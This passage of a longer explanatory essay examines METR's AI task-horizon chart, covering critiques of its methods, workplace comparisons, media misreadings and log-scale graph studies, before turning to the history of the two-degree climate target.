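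These results matter for how widely the older chart applies. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching a correct answer. This works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and is harder to use for choosing a research direction, where success may take months to show. A program could check every task in METR's original suite, so the suite tested models on the type of work that best suits their training.

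Adding other kinds of work makes measurement harder. Thomas Kwa, the original paper's first author, gave one reason in a note for METR nine months after the paper appeared. Any task that a program can grade can also be used to train AI, so METR would have to build more realistic tasks than AI developers do to avoid overestimating real-world performance. Tasks that only a person can judge avoid this problem, but experts have to grade every attempt and may disagree.

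Long tasks are another difficulty. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less, so METR had to build longer ones as models improved. Timing several professionals on a task that takes weeks is very expensive. If METR estimates the time instead, the human times behind the chart will rest partly on judgment.

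### Too few tasks near the limit

An agent's measured horizon depends most on the tasks around the point where it begins to fail, and there are few of these for recent systems. METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The interval for Opus 4.6, released about three months later, ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and METR had little evidence of where its limit was.

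The way to make the horizon more precise is to add different tasks rather than run the same ones more often, because a second attempt at a task often repeats the first one's result. METR's two public sets of results already contain 41,629 and 24,008 attempts, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026). But Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases an agent either succeeded every time it tried a given task or failed every time. If the attempts had been independent, as METR's basic model assumes, they would have expected that in about 60% of cases.

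Kwa accepts that having so few long tasks has become a problem, but argues that the paper's main result never depended on measuring each model's horizon precisely. The horizons range from seconds to hours, so a twofold error in one of them hardly affects a trend over six years. He also sees no point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

METR's chart is good evidence that task horizons have grown by orders of magnitude since 2019, but weaker evidence about whether the recent acceleration is real or will continue. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to the data and found that they matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

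The horizons at other success rates are even less certain. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the model's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models. Kwa's note suggests one reason, which is that METR's formula has a single slope for the whole curve. If a model succeeds at a few more very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the model's 80% horizon can fall even though it hasn't got worse at anything. METR could use a more flexible curve, but that would require more tasks.

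### Whose working time?

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR based its human completion times on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. Kwa replies that the testers were skilled professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. He concedes that the best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster, but says that using the same convention throughout mattered most.

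Familiarity with the work has an even larger effect on how long a task takes. On a small set of repairs to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who normally maintained it. The agents performed about as well as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. A one-hour task on METR's chart therefore takes a capable newcomer an hour, but a person who knows the software might need only a few minutes.

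Another doubt is whether METR should have left failed attempts out of its averages. On the longer tasks, people made 558 attempts and succeeded in only 286. METR excluded the failures because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the task. But someone who gives up after ten hours has provided some evidence that the task takes longer than that, so excluding the failures probably makes difficult tasks look shorter than they are.

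*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis published on 29 November 2026 by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, measured how much these choices matter. It treated the human times as uncertain and carried that uncertainty through to the horizons and the doubling time. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

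The mathematics explains most of this stability. If METR's human times are all too short by the same factor c, each true horizon is ch, and

log(ch) = log c + log h

Every point moves up by the same distance, log c, so the slope does not change. The reanalysis is a blog post, and AI wrote almost all of its code, but the author published the code for others to check. Its main finding also fits Kwa's view that errors in the human times would hardly affect the trend.

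The slope would change if the error grew or shrank with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the long tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, and the chart would understate growth. Estimated times could cause the same kind of error. Nguyen and Fithian report that an expert estimated the human time for 29% of the 228 tasks, and Kwa says a colleague warned that most of the longer tasks lack timed attempts. If METR misjudged those times, it could have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025.

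Results on another test suggest how large such an effect can be. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to open-source software, using engineers' estimates of how long each repair would take a human. The horizon doubled about every 70 days on these repairs, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. One explanation they consider is that the estimates assumed engineers who already knew the software, and so understated how long contractors would need, especially for the easier repairs.

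### Tests and ordinary work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Witkin criticizes them for this, drawing largely on limitations that Kwa and colleagues had already listed. A program scores the result, no other agents take part, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom carry a penalty. Kwa notes that most months-long work involves collaboration, but none of METR's tasks at the time involved interacting with a person.

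Kwa and colleagues tested part of this objection by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the task was novel or its environment kept changing. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones that took humans the same time. But they improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau. This suggests that messiness lowers the horizon more than it slows the trend, at least in this suite, where even the messy tasks were scored automatically. The weak results on judgment in November 2026 concern work outside the suite's range.

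The horizon also varies greatly between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other tests and found that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, as a person does, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. They were growing at similar rates, while the horizon for self-driving grew much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. A chart built from different tasks could have shown a horizon of minutes instead of the hours on METR's chart.

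### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praised the care that went into the tasks but argued that the chart was flawed because it used human time to measure difficulty. A computer may instantly do a job that takes people a long time because it is tedious, and an AI system may fail at a job that takes a person seconds.

The time a task takes people is sometimes a poor measure of how hard it is for AI. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents on long computer tasks, agents did worst relative to people on the tasks that people found easy, because these still required seeing the screen correctly and interacting with it. Kwa also cites OpenAI's finding that the price of freelance programming jobs did not predict whether a model would succeed. Price should roughly follow the hours a job takes, and he did not know why it failed to predict success.

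On METR's own tasks, human time predicts success fairly well overall. Nguyen and Fithian examined how closely by dropping the assumption that difficulty rises evenly each time human time doubles. In place of METR's formula, they used one that lets the data determine how human time converts into difficulty:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − βf(log₂t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, α is the system's ability, and f converts human time into difficulty. In METR's version, f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian allow it to bend but never to go down. They estimated it from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found it close to straight in most places but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means a half-hour task in METR's suite was not much harder for an AI system than a two-minute one.

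Where f rises slowly, progress on the chart looks faster than it is. The 50% horizon is the task length at which βf equals ability, α. If β is 0.6 and f rises by one unit per doubling of task length, an increase of 0.6 in ability doubles the horizon. Where f rises only a quarter as fast (an invented figure), the same increase doubles the horizon four times, making it 16 times as long. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on the chart.

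They tested their models by fitting them to some families of tasks and predicting the results on others. The new models did better on all 12 scores. Most of the improvement came from systems from around the time of GPT-4, whose horizons METR put between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the corrected values fell outside METR's confidence intervals. For the strongest recent systems, the old and new curves were nearly the same.

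The results also partly support METR. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted ability, α, instead of the time horizon, the points almost exactly matched METR's original chart after rescaling. METR's straight-line assumption had averaged out the bend, so its chart may track ability better than it tracks the time horizon. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential trend, but they warn that difficulty may not keep rising evenly with human time on tasks longer than those METR has tested.

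The S-shape of METR's curve matters less than this conversion. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared the curve with a different formula on a set of mathematical programming problems. Both ranked the models in much the same way and gave horizons of a similar order of magnitude. The paper treats the curve as a convenient summary of results on one test and doesn't claim that it describes how a model's reasoning fails.

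### Workplace data from OpenAI and Google

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Ramez Naam compared benchmark horizons with data on how agents perform inside AI companies. He calculated that agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted upward to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. The corresponding benchmark estimates were roughly six and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times as long.

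The six- and nine-hour figures are estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not METR measurements. The research organisation Epoch AI computes this index from many AI tests. Among the models METR had measured, the 80% horizon doubled with each rise of about five points on the index. The estimates rest on the assumption that newer models follow the same pattern. The last measured value on Naam's chart is 4 hours, for Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, although the models were released months apart.

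The two sides also define an hour of work differently. METR's contractors were new to the software, and Kwa and colleagues found that such newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew it. If the companies' estimates refer to employees who know the software, this would account for much of the gap and reduce the 33-fold difference at OpenAI to between two- and sevenfold. Naam knew of this problem and estimated that newcomers took up to ten times as long, which would leave a gap of about threefold. The range of 5 to 18 comes from a handful of repairs at one organisation, so none of these corrected figures is precise.

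Naam also argues that real-world progress is much slower than the benchmark predicts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures that make it possible to check this roughly. Between March and October, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that should take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Putting those figures into METR's formula, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of each range, gives these horizons:

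| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 80% | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The horizon doubled about every five months at a 50% success rate, close to the pace on METR's chart, but barely changed at 80%. The 80% values are very approximate, because the calculation draws a curve through only two points for each month and these values are far outside the range of those points. Still, the slow growth that Naam found may depend largely on his choice of success rate.

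The 80% level is a reasonable choice for a company that needs reliable work, but it is very sensitive to failures on short tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run its models. If agents are bad at some kinds of work at any length, their average success may reach 80% only on very short tasks, even as they become able to do much longer ones.

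The mix of tasks can also change. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports OpenAI's warning that employees may have given agents different work as the models improved. If employees gave them harder tasks, the success rates would understate progress. METR avoids this by giving every model the same tasks, but nobody needs those tasks done. Naam had almost no Anthropic data to compare. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

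METR's chart measures improvement on a fixed set of well-defined problems, while the company figures measure how often agents complete the work that employees choose to give them. Naam's comparison is good evidence against using a benchmark horizon to predict what an agent can do unaided in an office, though it does not refute METR's trend. Kwa had similarly warned in his note that a horizon of a given length does not mean people can delegate all shorter tasks.

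### Replacing the tasks

The analyser at Mauna Loa can measure 320 ppm of carbon dioxide or 430 ppm on the same reference scale. But METR's task suite has an upper limit. Once models solve nearly all of its tasks, the suite can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. METR then has to add harder tasks and show that an hour on the new suite means the same as an hour on the old one.

The usual way to link two versions of a test is to run the same systems on both. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite and 5 hours 20 minutes on the January 2026 version. Since the model was the same, the increase of about 11% came from the measurement. METR attributed such changes mainly to the different tasks and random variation between runs, and to a lesser extent to new software for running the tests. If METR had compared an old model on the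 old suite with a new model on the new one, readers could have mistaken the effect of the new measurement for progress.

One shared model is not enough to link two task suites, because the difference in measured horizon may vary with the model's ability. New tasks could raise a weak model's horizon and lower a strong one's. METR therefore needs several models of widely varying ability that it can still run. Even for the original paper, Kwa and colleagues could not obtain the first public versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so they tested the closest substitutes and plotted them at the original release dates.

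The November 2026 tasks make the link harder, since no early model can do anything useful on a problem that takes a person weeks, and judgment tasks may not belong on the same scale. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch shows that the relation between human time and difficulty can change even within one suite. A new set of long tasks could add another bend right where the old tasks end.

METR publishes its code and the results of individual runs, which is how Nguyen and Fithian, and also ErnestScribbler, recalculated the horizons. It keeps most of the tasks private so that developers can't train models on them, but this also prevents outsiders from easily repeating the measurements. The Epoch Capabilities Index is the closest thing to a second measure. It has recently risen by about 14 points a year, which at five points per doubling implies that horizons double roughly every four months. That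 agrees with METR's recent trend, but the conversion rate comes from METR's own measurements, so the index can't be used to check whether METR's hours are right.

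## How the task-horizon chart is read and what it has influenced

METR's chart has reached many people who know nothing about its task suite or confidence intervals. It first appeared in a research paper in March 2025 and soon spread on social media. Marcus complained that users there applied the results to every kind of task, which the paper had not done.

In February 2026, METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6 brought the chart into general news. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a Sky News report that the British radio station republished, said the tech world seemed to wait eagerly for each update. It quoted METR's Joel Becker as saying his team was "increasingly nervous about the measurements that we're putting out there". MIT Technology Review called the chart the most misunderstood graph in AI, and Sydney Von Arx, also of METR, told the magazine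 that people were reading too much into it. In March, Thompson's *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* (2026) repeated her warning and proposed a variant of Goodhart's law in which a measure that becomes a meme gains popularity and loses precision.

The *New York Times* profiled METR that spring, and The Star ran the same article under the title *How do you measure an AI boom?* According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review returned to the subject in November and blamed the misreadings on the complexity of METR's measures.

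Most of these reports included caveats, but their numbers could quickly go out of date. On 17 March, Thompson gave the horizon of Anthropic's latest model as more than 14 hours. Two weeks later, Lee gave it as 12 hours. The model had not changed, and the figure most likely fell because METR corrected its curve-fitting that month.

### What the chart does not measure

The vertical axis shows how long people took to do the same tasks as the AI systems. Because it is marked in minutes and hours, some readers think it shows how long a system can keep working, though a system that runs all night may still fail. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, for example, told its readers that AI had been doubling the time it can "stay on task" every seven months.

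Coast FM reported that AI was getting "twice as good" every seven months, which also overstates what a doubled horizon means. If a system's 50% horizon rises from one hour to two, and the slope is 0.6 as in the earlier example, its chance of completing a one-hour task rises from 50% to 65%, an improvement that few people would call twice as good.

The success rate is also sometimes misread. The profile in The Star described the horizon as the length of task an agent could complete "reliably", although at the 50% level it fails as often as it succeeds. Coast FM explained this correctly and added that a business run on such a system would not last long. Whether a 50% success rate is useful depends on how the output is used. *Misplaced panic over AI progress* contrasts a researcher, who can check each result and discard the failures, with a company that sends results straight to customers and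 needs a success rate between 95% and 99.9%.

METR cannot tell from its data how long a task AI systems can complete with 99% reliability. In METR's formula, with the same slope of 0.6, the 99% horizon is 7.7 doublings below the 50% horizon. A system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about five minutes, but the formula may be badly wrong so far from the middle of the curve. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If broken tasks kept every model from scoring above 98%, every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

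Software tasks are also a poor stand-in for work in general. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* says many people read the original paper as predicting that AI would be ready to automate much of the economy within five years. That would follow only if the software results held for everything a person can do remotely in a month. *Where's my ten minute AGI* gives a counterexample from OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks that took people a median of about 112 seconds. People scored about 73%, while the best systems of the time scored a little over 40%. Yet AI systems could already find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

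Marcus suspected that developers had recently produced a lot of extra training data for software, which would be harder to do in other fields. The weak results on judgment in METR's November 2026 update partly support his view, but models had improved at judgment too. Newsroom America reported that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing new AI tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

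The line also does not forecast unemployment. How many jobs AI replaces also depends on what firms choose to delegate, what it costs and how much new work appears. In February 2026, Coast FM reported that British and American employment statistics showed little sign of an effect from AI and that advertisements for software engineers were increasing. Becker pointed out that such statistics lag the economy by some months, so they could not rule out an effect that had just begun.

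A rising horizon does not guarantee that people who use AI get more done. Horizons had already been growing for years when METR ran a randomised trial of AI coding tools in 2025. Developers in the trial thought the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they were actually 19% slower. In a follow-up in early 2026, METR estimated that the tools now probably made developers about 20% faster.

The chart is also of little use for predicting an AI takeover. The *New York Times* asked METR's researchers how likely it was that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build ever better successors, would begin in 2026. Their answers ranged from less than 1% to around 10%, so even people who know the chart very well differed by a factor of ten or more.

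### One line, opposite conclusions

Optimists use the chart to argue that AI will soon be able to do most skilled work. In *The most important graph in AI*, Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, concedes that most valuable work is nothing like a well-defined, hour-long task. People have to decide what needs doing, coordinate with colleagues and work on projects for weeks. He considers current AI very bad at all of this, but thinks the graph suggests that is about to change.

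Others respond to the same trend with dread. Coast FM reported that after one update a METR researcher wrote to his old college friends that he expected far more chaos than the world had experienced in their lifetimes. Becker said he had stopped paying into a pension since understanding the trend, though he thought AI might bring extraordinary benefits as well as dangers.

Both camps extend the chart's trend line into the future and assume that progress in software will carry over to other work. They disagree about what would happen next, especially whether people could control the resulting AI systems. The chart contains no data on that, so a longer or more precise series would not resolve the disagreement.

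Sceptics reject the assumption that the other two groups share. Naam cites an estimate by Todd, based on Anthropic's own capability index, that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. He contrasts this with task lengths of only minutes from inside Google and OpenAI. Part of the gap comes from differences in the success rate and in whose hours each side counts. Better workplace data could resolve much of this argument, because it concerns what AI systems can do now.

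Extending the line is also a problem because METR has never precisely defined the full range of tasks from which it drew its suite. METR warns in its note that reasonable extrapolations could therefore give quite different trends. A "one-year horizon", for example, would depend on which year-long tasks someone had in mind.

### Straight line or cliff

The choice of axis changes how the same growth looks. If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

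H = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

On a linear axis, where each centimetre stands for the same number of hours, this curve stays near the bottom for years and then shoots up. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log₂H = log₂H₀ + t/d

If the task horizon doubles at regular intervals, its base-2 logarithm plotted against time is a straight line with a slope of 1/d, where d is the doubling time. Each centimetre on a logarithmic axis represents the same multiplication, so every doubling has the same height, and the line bends only if the doubling time changes.

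The difference is large for METR's data. The table shows where the horizons listed earlier fall on two charts, each 16 cm tall, with GPT-2 at the bottom and Claude Mythos Preview at the top.

| System | 50% horizon | Height on a linear axis | Height on a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 4 minutes | 0.1 cm | 7.5 cm |
| o1 (2024) | 40 minutes | 0.7 cm | 11.0 cm |
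| GPT-5 (2025) | 3 hours | 3.0 cm | 13.4 cm |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 12 hours | 12.0 cm | 15.6 cm |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | At least 16 hours | 16.0 cm | 16.0 cm |

The linear chart looks almost flat before 2025, although the horizon had already grown 1,200-fold by then. The logarithmic chart shows that early growth but makes the step from 12 to 16 hours barely visible, although those four hours are more than the horizon gained from GPT-2 to GPT-5.

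The choice of axis also affects how uncertain the estimates look. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, would be 61 cm tall on the linear chart and 4 cm tall on the logarithmic one. The Keeling curve looks much the same on either axis because carbon dioxide has risen by only about 38% since 1958.

### How people read logarithmic graphs

In 2020 newspapers printed COVID-19 graphs on both linear and logarithmic scales. In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (2020), Romano, Sotis and colleagues tested how people understood them. They recruited 2,074 US residents online and randomly showed each person a graph of total American deaths on one of the two scales. They asked about worry and policy first, so that the comprehension questions would not influence those answers.

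They then asked whether deaths had increased more between 31 March and 6 April or between 6 and 12 April. According to their regression results, about 84% of the linear group answered correctly, against 41% of the logarithmic group. On a similar question about an invented infection, which news reports could not help them answer, the figures were about 92% and 10%. If the logarithmic group had been guessing, about half would have been right. Most of them probably read the axis as if it were linear and took a flatter line to mean fewer additional deaths.

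The participants also predicted the total for 25 April, a week ahead. Romano and colleagues counted a prediction as accurate if it fell within the 95% range of a standard forecasting model, from about 49,200 to 62,600 deaths. The actual total was 54,256. About 41% of the linear group and 30% of the logarithmic group gave accurate predictions. The logarithmic graph led people to predict more deaths than the linear one did, although logarithmic graphs are often said to make growth look less dramatic.

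The evidence that the axis changed attitudes is much weaker. The linear group was slightly more worried about the health crisis, but without controlling for other variables, the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.08). The same simple comparison showed no clear effect on support for closing businesses, when to reopen them, wearing masks or a tax to pay for masks. Several effects became statistically significant once the researchers controlled for other variables, including participants' answers to the comprehension questions. But the axis had itself changed those answers, so controlling for them can distort the results, and the simple comparison between randomly assigned groups is safer.

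A Canadian experiment found no effect on attitudes. Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, randomly showed 2,500 people a linear graph of cases, a logarithmic one or no graph. All three groups supported the stay-at-home order about equally and expected it to last about as long. But 54% of participants gave the order the highest score, which left little room for an increase, and many had probably seen such graphs already. The researchers caution that the result may not hold in other settings.

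A logarithmic axis may even be better for predicting steady exponential growth. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* found that it gave people a more intuitive sense of how an epidemic growing by around 31% would continue, because they only had to extend a straight line. American deaths, by contrast, were growing by less than 5% a day in the week that Romano's participants had to predict, and the growth was slowing.

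The comprehension question in Romano's study, which week had added more deaths, also suited a linear graph. Readers of METR's chart more often need to know whether the doubling time has changed, which a logarithmic axis shows directly. A logarithmic axis is therefore the better default for METR, provided the accompanying text gives a few values in hours. But a straight line is easy to extend, even without good reason to think the trend will continue.

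None of these experiments used METR's chart. They took place while COVID-19 was killing people, and everyone understood what a death was, whereas most people would need a time horizon explained to them. The experiments give some reason to expect the public to misread the chart, but little reason to think that redrawing it would worry people more.

### Forecasters, companies and investors

The clearest sign of the chart's influence comes from professional and amateur AI forecasters. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) recalled seeing fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by then. GPT-5, released that month, reached about three hours. He calculated that horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 210 days historically, and concluded that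 progress was somewhat faster than before but had not made any very large jumps. Greenblatt used the chart as an indicator is meant to be used, comparing an expectation with a measurement and revising his view, in this case in the less alarming direction.

*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress, came out soon after METR's paper, but its authors had formed their views and written most of the scenario before they saw the chart. Naam and others have since used task horizons to judge how far the scenario has come true.

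AI companies have taken up the measure too. According to the *New York Times* profile, OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to beat each other's scores. Under Goodhart's law, such competition can make a measure less reliable. OpenAI also sorts its own research tasks by the hours of human work they should require, which is METR's unit. This may reflect METR's influence, though a company that manages researchers could easily have thought of hours by itself. In November, OpenAI compared its agents' performance on employees' tasks with their performance on METR's suite. It argues that AI developers should have to publish indicators of how far AI is speeding up AI research.

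Claims about the chart's influence on investors are bigger and harder to check. The profile says it is perhaps only a slight exaggeration that the chart is holding up the global stock market, and that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars hoping to continue its upward trend. It gives no trading data and names no investment that depended on the chart. Companies would want better models even without the chart, because they can sell them.

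Firsthand experience can also change investors' minds about AI. Banyan Hill's newsletter describes how Ken Griffin, the founder of the hedge fund Citadel, had dismissed much of the excitement about AI but felt "fairly depressed" one Friday. He had watched AI agents at his firm do work in hours or days that used to take teams of highly trained people weeks or months. The newsletter presents METR's chart as an explanation of such stories, but it attributes Griffin's change of mind to what he saw at work.

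### What voters worry about

The *New York Times* profile claims that no other data on AI has captured the public's attention like METR's chart, but it describes only AI researchers, Wall Street investors and industry watchers as obsessed with it. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, told the newspaper that METR's work had reached "broader audiences" beyond Silicon Valley, but he did not say how broad they were.

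Surveys suggest that most Americans have more immediate concerns. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) asked people to rate eight possible harms from AI on a seven-point scale. Faked photos and audio that could manipulate an election came first, with almost 40% extremely concerned and another 18% very concerned. AI-generated calls or messages that trick people into giving up personal information came second, with just over half very or extremely concerned. For health care provided by robots, that share was 32%. The researchers chose the list, so the ranking cannot show what people would have named unprompted. Still, being harmed by a longer time horizon is much harder to imagine than being the victim of a scam call.

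Public concern about AI was also rising before METR first published its chart in March 2025, so the chart cannot have caused that earlier rise. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports results from AIMS, a repeated, nationally representative survey of Americans. Between 2021 and 2023, respondents came to see AI as more of a threat and to expect sentient AI sooner. The survey also found widespread support for slowing down and regulating advanced AI.

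The survey cannot establish that shorter timelines make people more concerned. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and using it or reading about it could have made people both expect advanced AI sooner and feel more threatened by it. People who already feel threatened may also guess earlier dates. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that gives randomly chosen people different timelines, or shows only some of them the chart, and then measures their concern.

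## The two-degree target: a limit drawn on a temperature scale

The Keeling curve and METR's chart show how fast something is growing, but neither shows how much of it would be too much. Governments have agreed on a limit for global warming. In 2010 they committed to keeping the global average temperature less than 2 °C above its pre-industrial level, and in 2015 they added the aim of holding the rise to 1.5 °C.

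The two-degree target started as an economist's rough guess, and over the next 30 years its supporters gave several different reasons for it. Scientists did not discover a danger that begins at two degrees, though people often assume they did.

### Where the number came from

*Three views of two degrees* (Jaeger and Jaeger, 2010) traces the limit to papers the economist William Nordhaus wrote in 1975 and 1977. Nordhaus thought it reasonable to keep the effects of carbon dioxide within the normal range of long-term climate variation. The climate was already near the warm end of that range, so he reasoned that another two or three degrees would make it warmer than at any time in the past several hundred thousand years. He cited no data for this and called his way of setting the standard "deeply unsatisfactory", and by 2010 he had forgotten making the suggestion.

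Two degrees was also close to a figure that climate scientists already used. Cointe, Ravon and Guérin (2011), in *2°C*, explain that researchers had long compared climate models by how much warming each predicted if carbon dioxide doubled. Most predictions fell between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, and Nordhaus treated a doubling as roughly equivalent to two degrees.

A conference in Bellagio, Italy, proposed two degrees as an upper limit in 1987. Three years later the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, an international panel, gave a different reason for the limit. It expected the risks of grave damage to ecosystems and of nonlinear responses (changes out of proportion to the warming that causes them) to increase rapidly above two degrees. But the panel did not consider two degrees safe. Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* (2014) points out that the panel's report also warned of rapid and unpredictable responses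 above 1 °C.

In 1992 governments signed the United Nations climate convention, which commits them to preventing "dangerous" human interference with the climate but gives no number. The German government's scientific advisers supplied one in 1995. They estimated that global average temperature had ranged from 10.4 °C to 16.1 °C over roughly the last 800,000 years, and they allowed an extra half a degree at each end. The average in 1995 was about 15.3 °C, after 0.7 °C of warming since pre-industrial times. That gives

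16.1 + 0.5 − 15.3 = 1.3 °C of further warming

1.3 + 0.7 = 2.0 °C above the pre-industrial level

The extra half a degree was a judgment. Without it, the same calculation produces a limit of 1.5 °C.

Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, the physicist whose ideas this calculation drew on, persuaded Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister. In 1996 she and the other European Union (EU) environment ministers adopted the two-degree limit, citing the seriousness of the risk and the speed of the change. They added that carbon dioxide concentrations below 550 ppm should guide cuts in emissions. Later studies found that 550 ppm would probably cause more than two degrees of warming, and negotiators came to pair the limit with 450 ppm instead, which made it much stricter even though it was still two degrees.

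### From Brussels to Paris

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission cuts for industrialised countries and did not mention two degrees. The EU brought up the two-degree limit again in 2005, this time arguing on economic grounds that its benefits would exceed its costs. The limit had little support for a while. According to Carbon Brief, American diplomats reportedly removed references to two degrees from a draft statement at the 2008 summit of the G8, a group of large industrial economies.

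Negotiators had other options, including a limit on greenhouse gas concentrations. Cointe and colleagues counted how often each target appeared in a large collection of scientific papers and negotiating documents. Mentions of the two followed a similar pattern until about 2008, when "2 °C" became far more common. The counting tool was an early version that could miss synonyms, but the difference was large.

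Cointe and colleagues give several reasons why countries chose a temperature limit over a limit on concentrations. Temperature is easier to explain than parts per million, and it connects emissions to the damage they cause. A limit on concentrations would also have fixed fairly closely how much carbon dioxide the world could emit, leading directly to an argument over each country's share. A temperature limit postponed that argument, which helped large developing countries accept the limit in 2009. Cointe and colleagues write that countries could agree only on the vaguest and least binding of the available targets.

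The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had never recommended a two-degree limit when the Copenhagen Accord of December 2009 described it as "the scientific view". The IPCC's 2001 report gave two degrees as the EU's position and noted that mentioning it did not imply agreement that the level was desirable.

Newspapers passed on the same impression. Just before the Copenhagen conference, 56 of them said in a joint editorial that the science was complex but the facts were clear, and that the world had to limit warming to 2 °C. Governments formally adopted the limit at Cancún a year later.

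The small island states had objected since at least 2007 that two degrees was too much, and in 2009 they called for 1.5 °C. Bolivia wanted 1 °C. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments combined the two main positions by promising to hold warming "well below" 2 °C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. Supporters of the lower limit pointed to the harm that poor countries with low-lying coasts would suffer even at two degrees.

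### Cliff, bargain or meeting place

Jaeger and Jaeger sort the justifications into a catastrophe view, a cost-benefit view and a focal point view.

The evidence available in 2010 did not show the abrupt onset of disaster at two degrees that the catastrophe view assumes. Jaeger and Jaeger examined a possible breakdown of the Atlantic currents that bring warmth to northern Europe. In one assessment, experts' estimates of the chance of a breakdown this century ranged from 0 to 80%, and computer simulations suggested that it would not happen if warming stayed below 2.5 °C. The assessment also found the likely economic losses in Europe surprisingly small, though it did not analyse possible effects on weather in the Southern Hemisphere. These findings pointed to a limit above two degrees.

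The risk of sea-level rise supported a limit below two degrees. James Hansen and colleagues argued in 2008 that carbon dioxide should fall from 385 ppm to 350 ppm or less, partly because two degrees of warming might raise the sea by more than 30 metres over the next few millennia. Some parts of the climate system may well have tipping points, but they don't all lie at the same temperature.

In the cost-benefit view, the two-degree limit is a trade-off between the cost of cutting emissions and the damage the cuts prevent. A limit is optimal when making it slightly stricter would cost exactly as much as the extra damage it would prevent, so comparing total cost with total damage prevented is not enough to find it.

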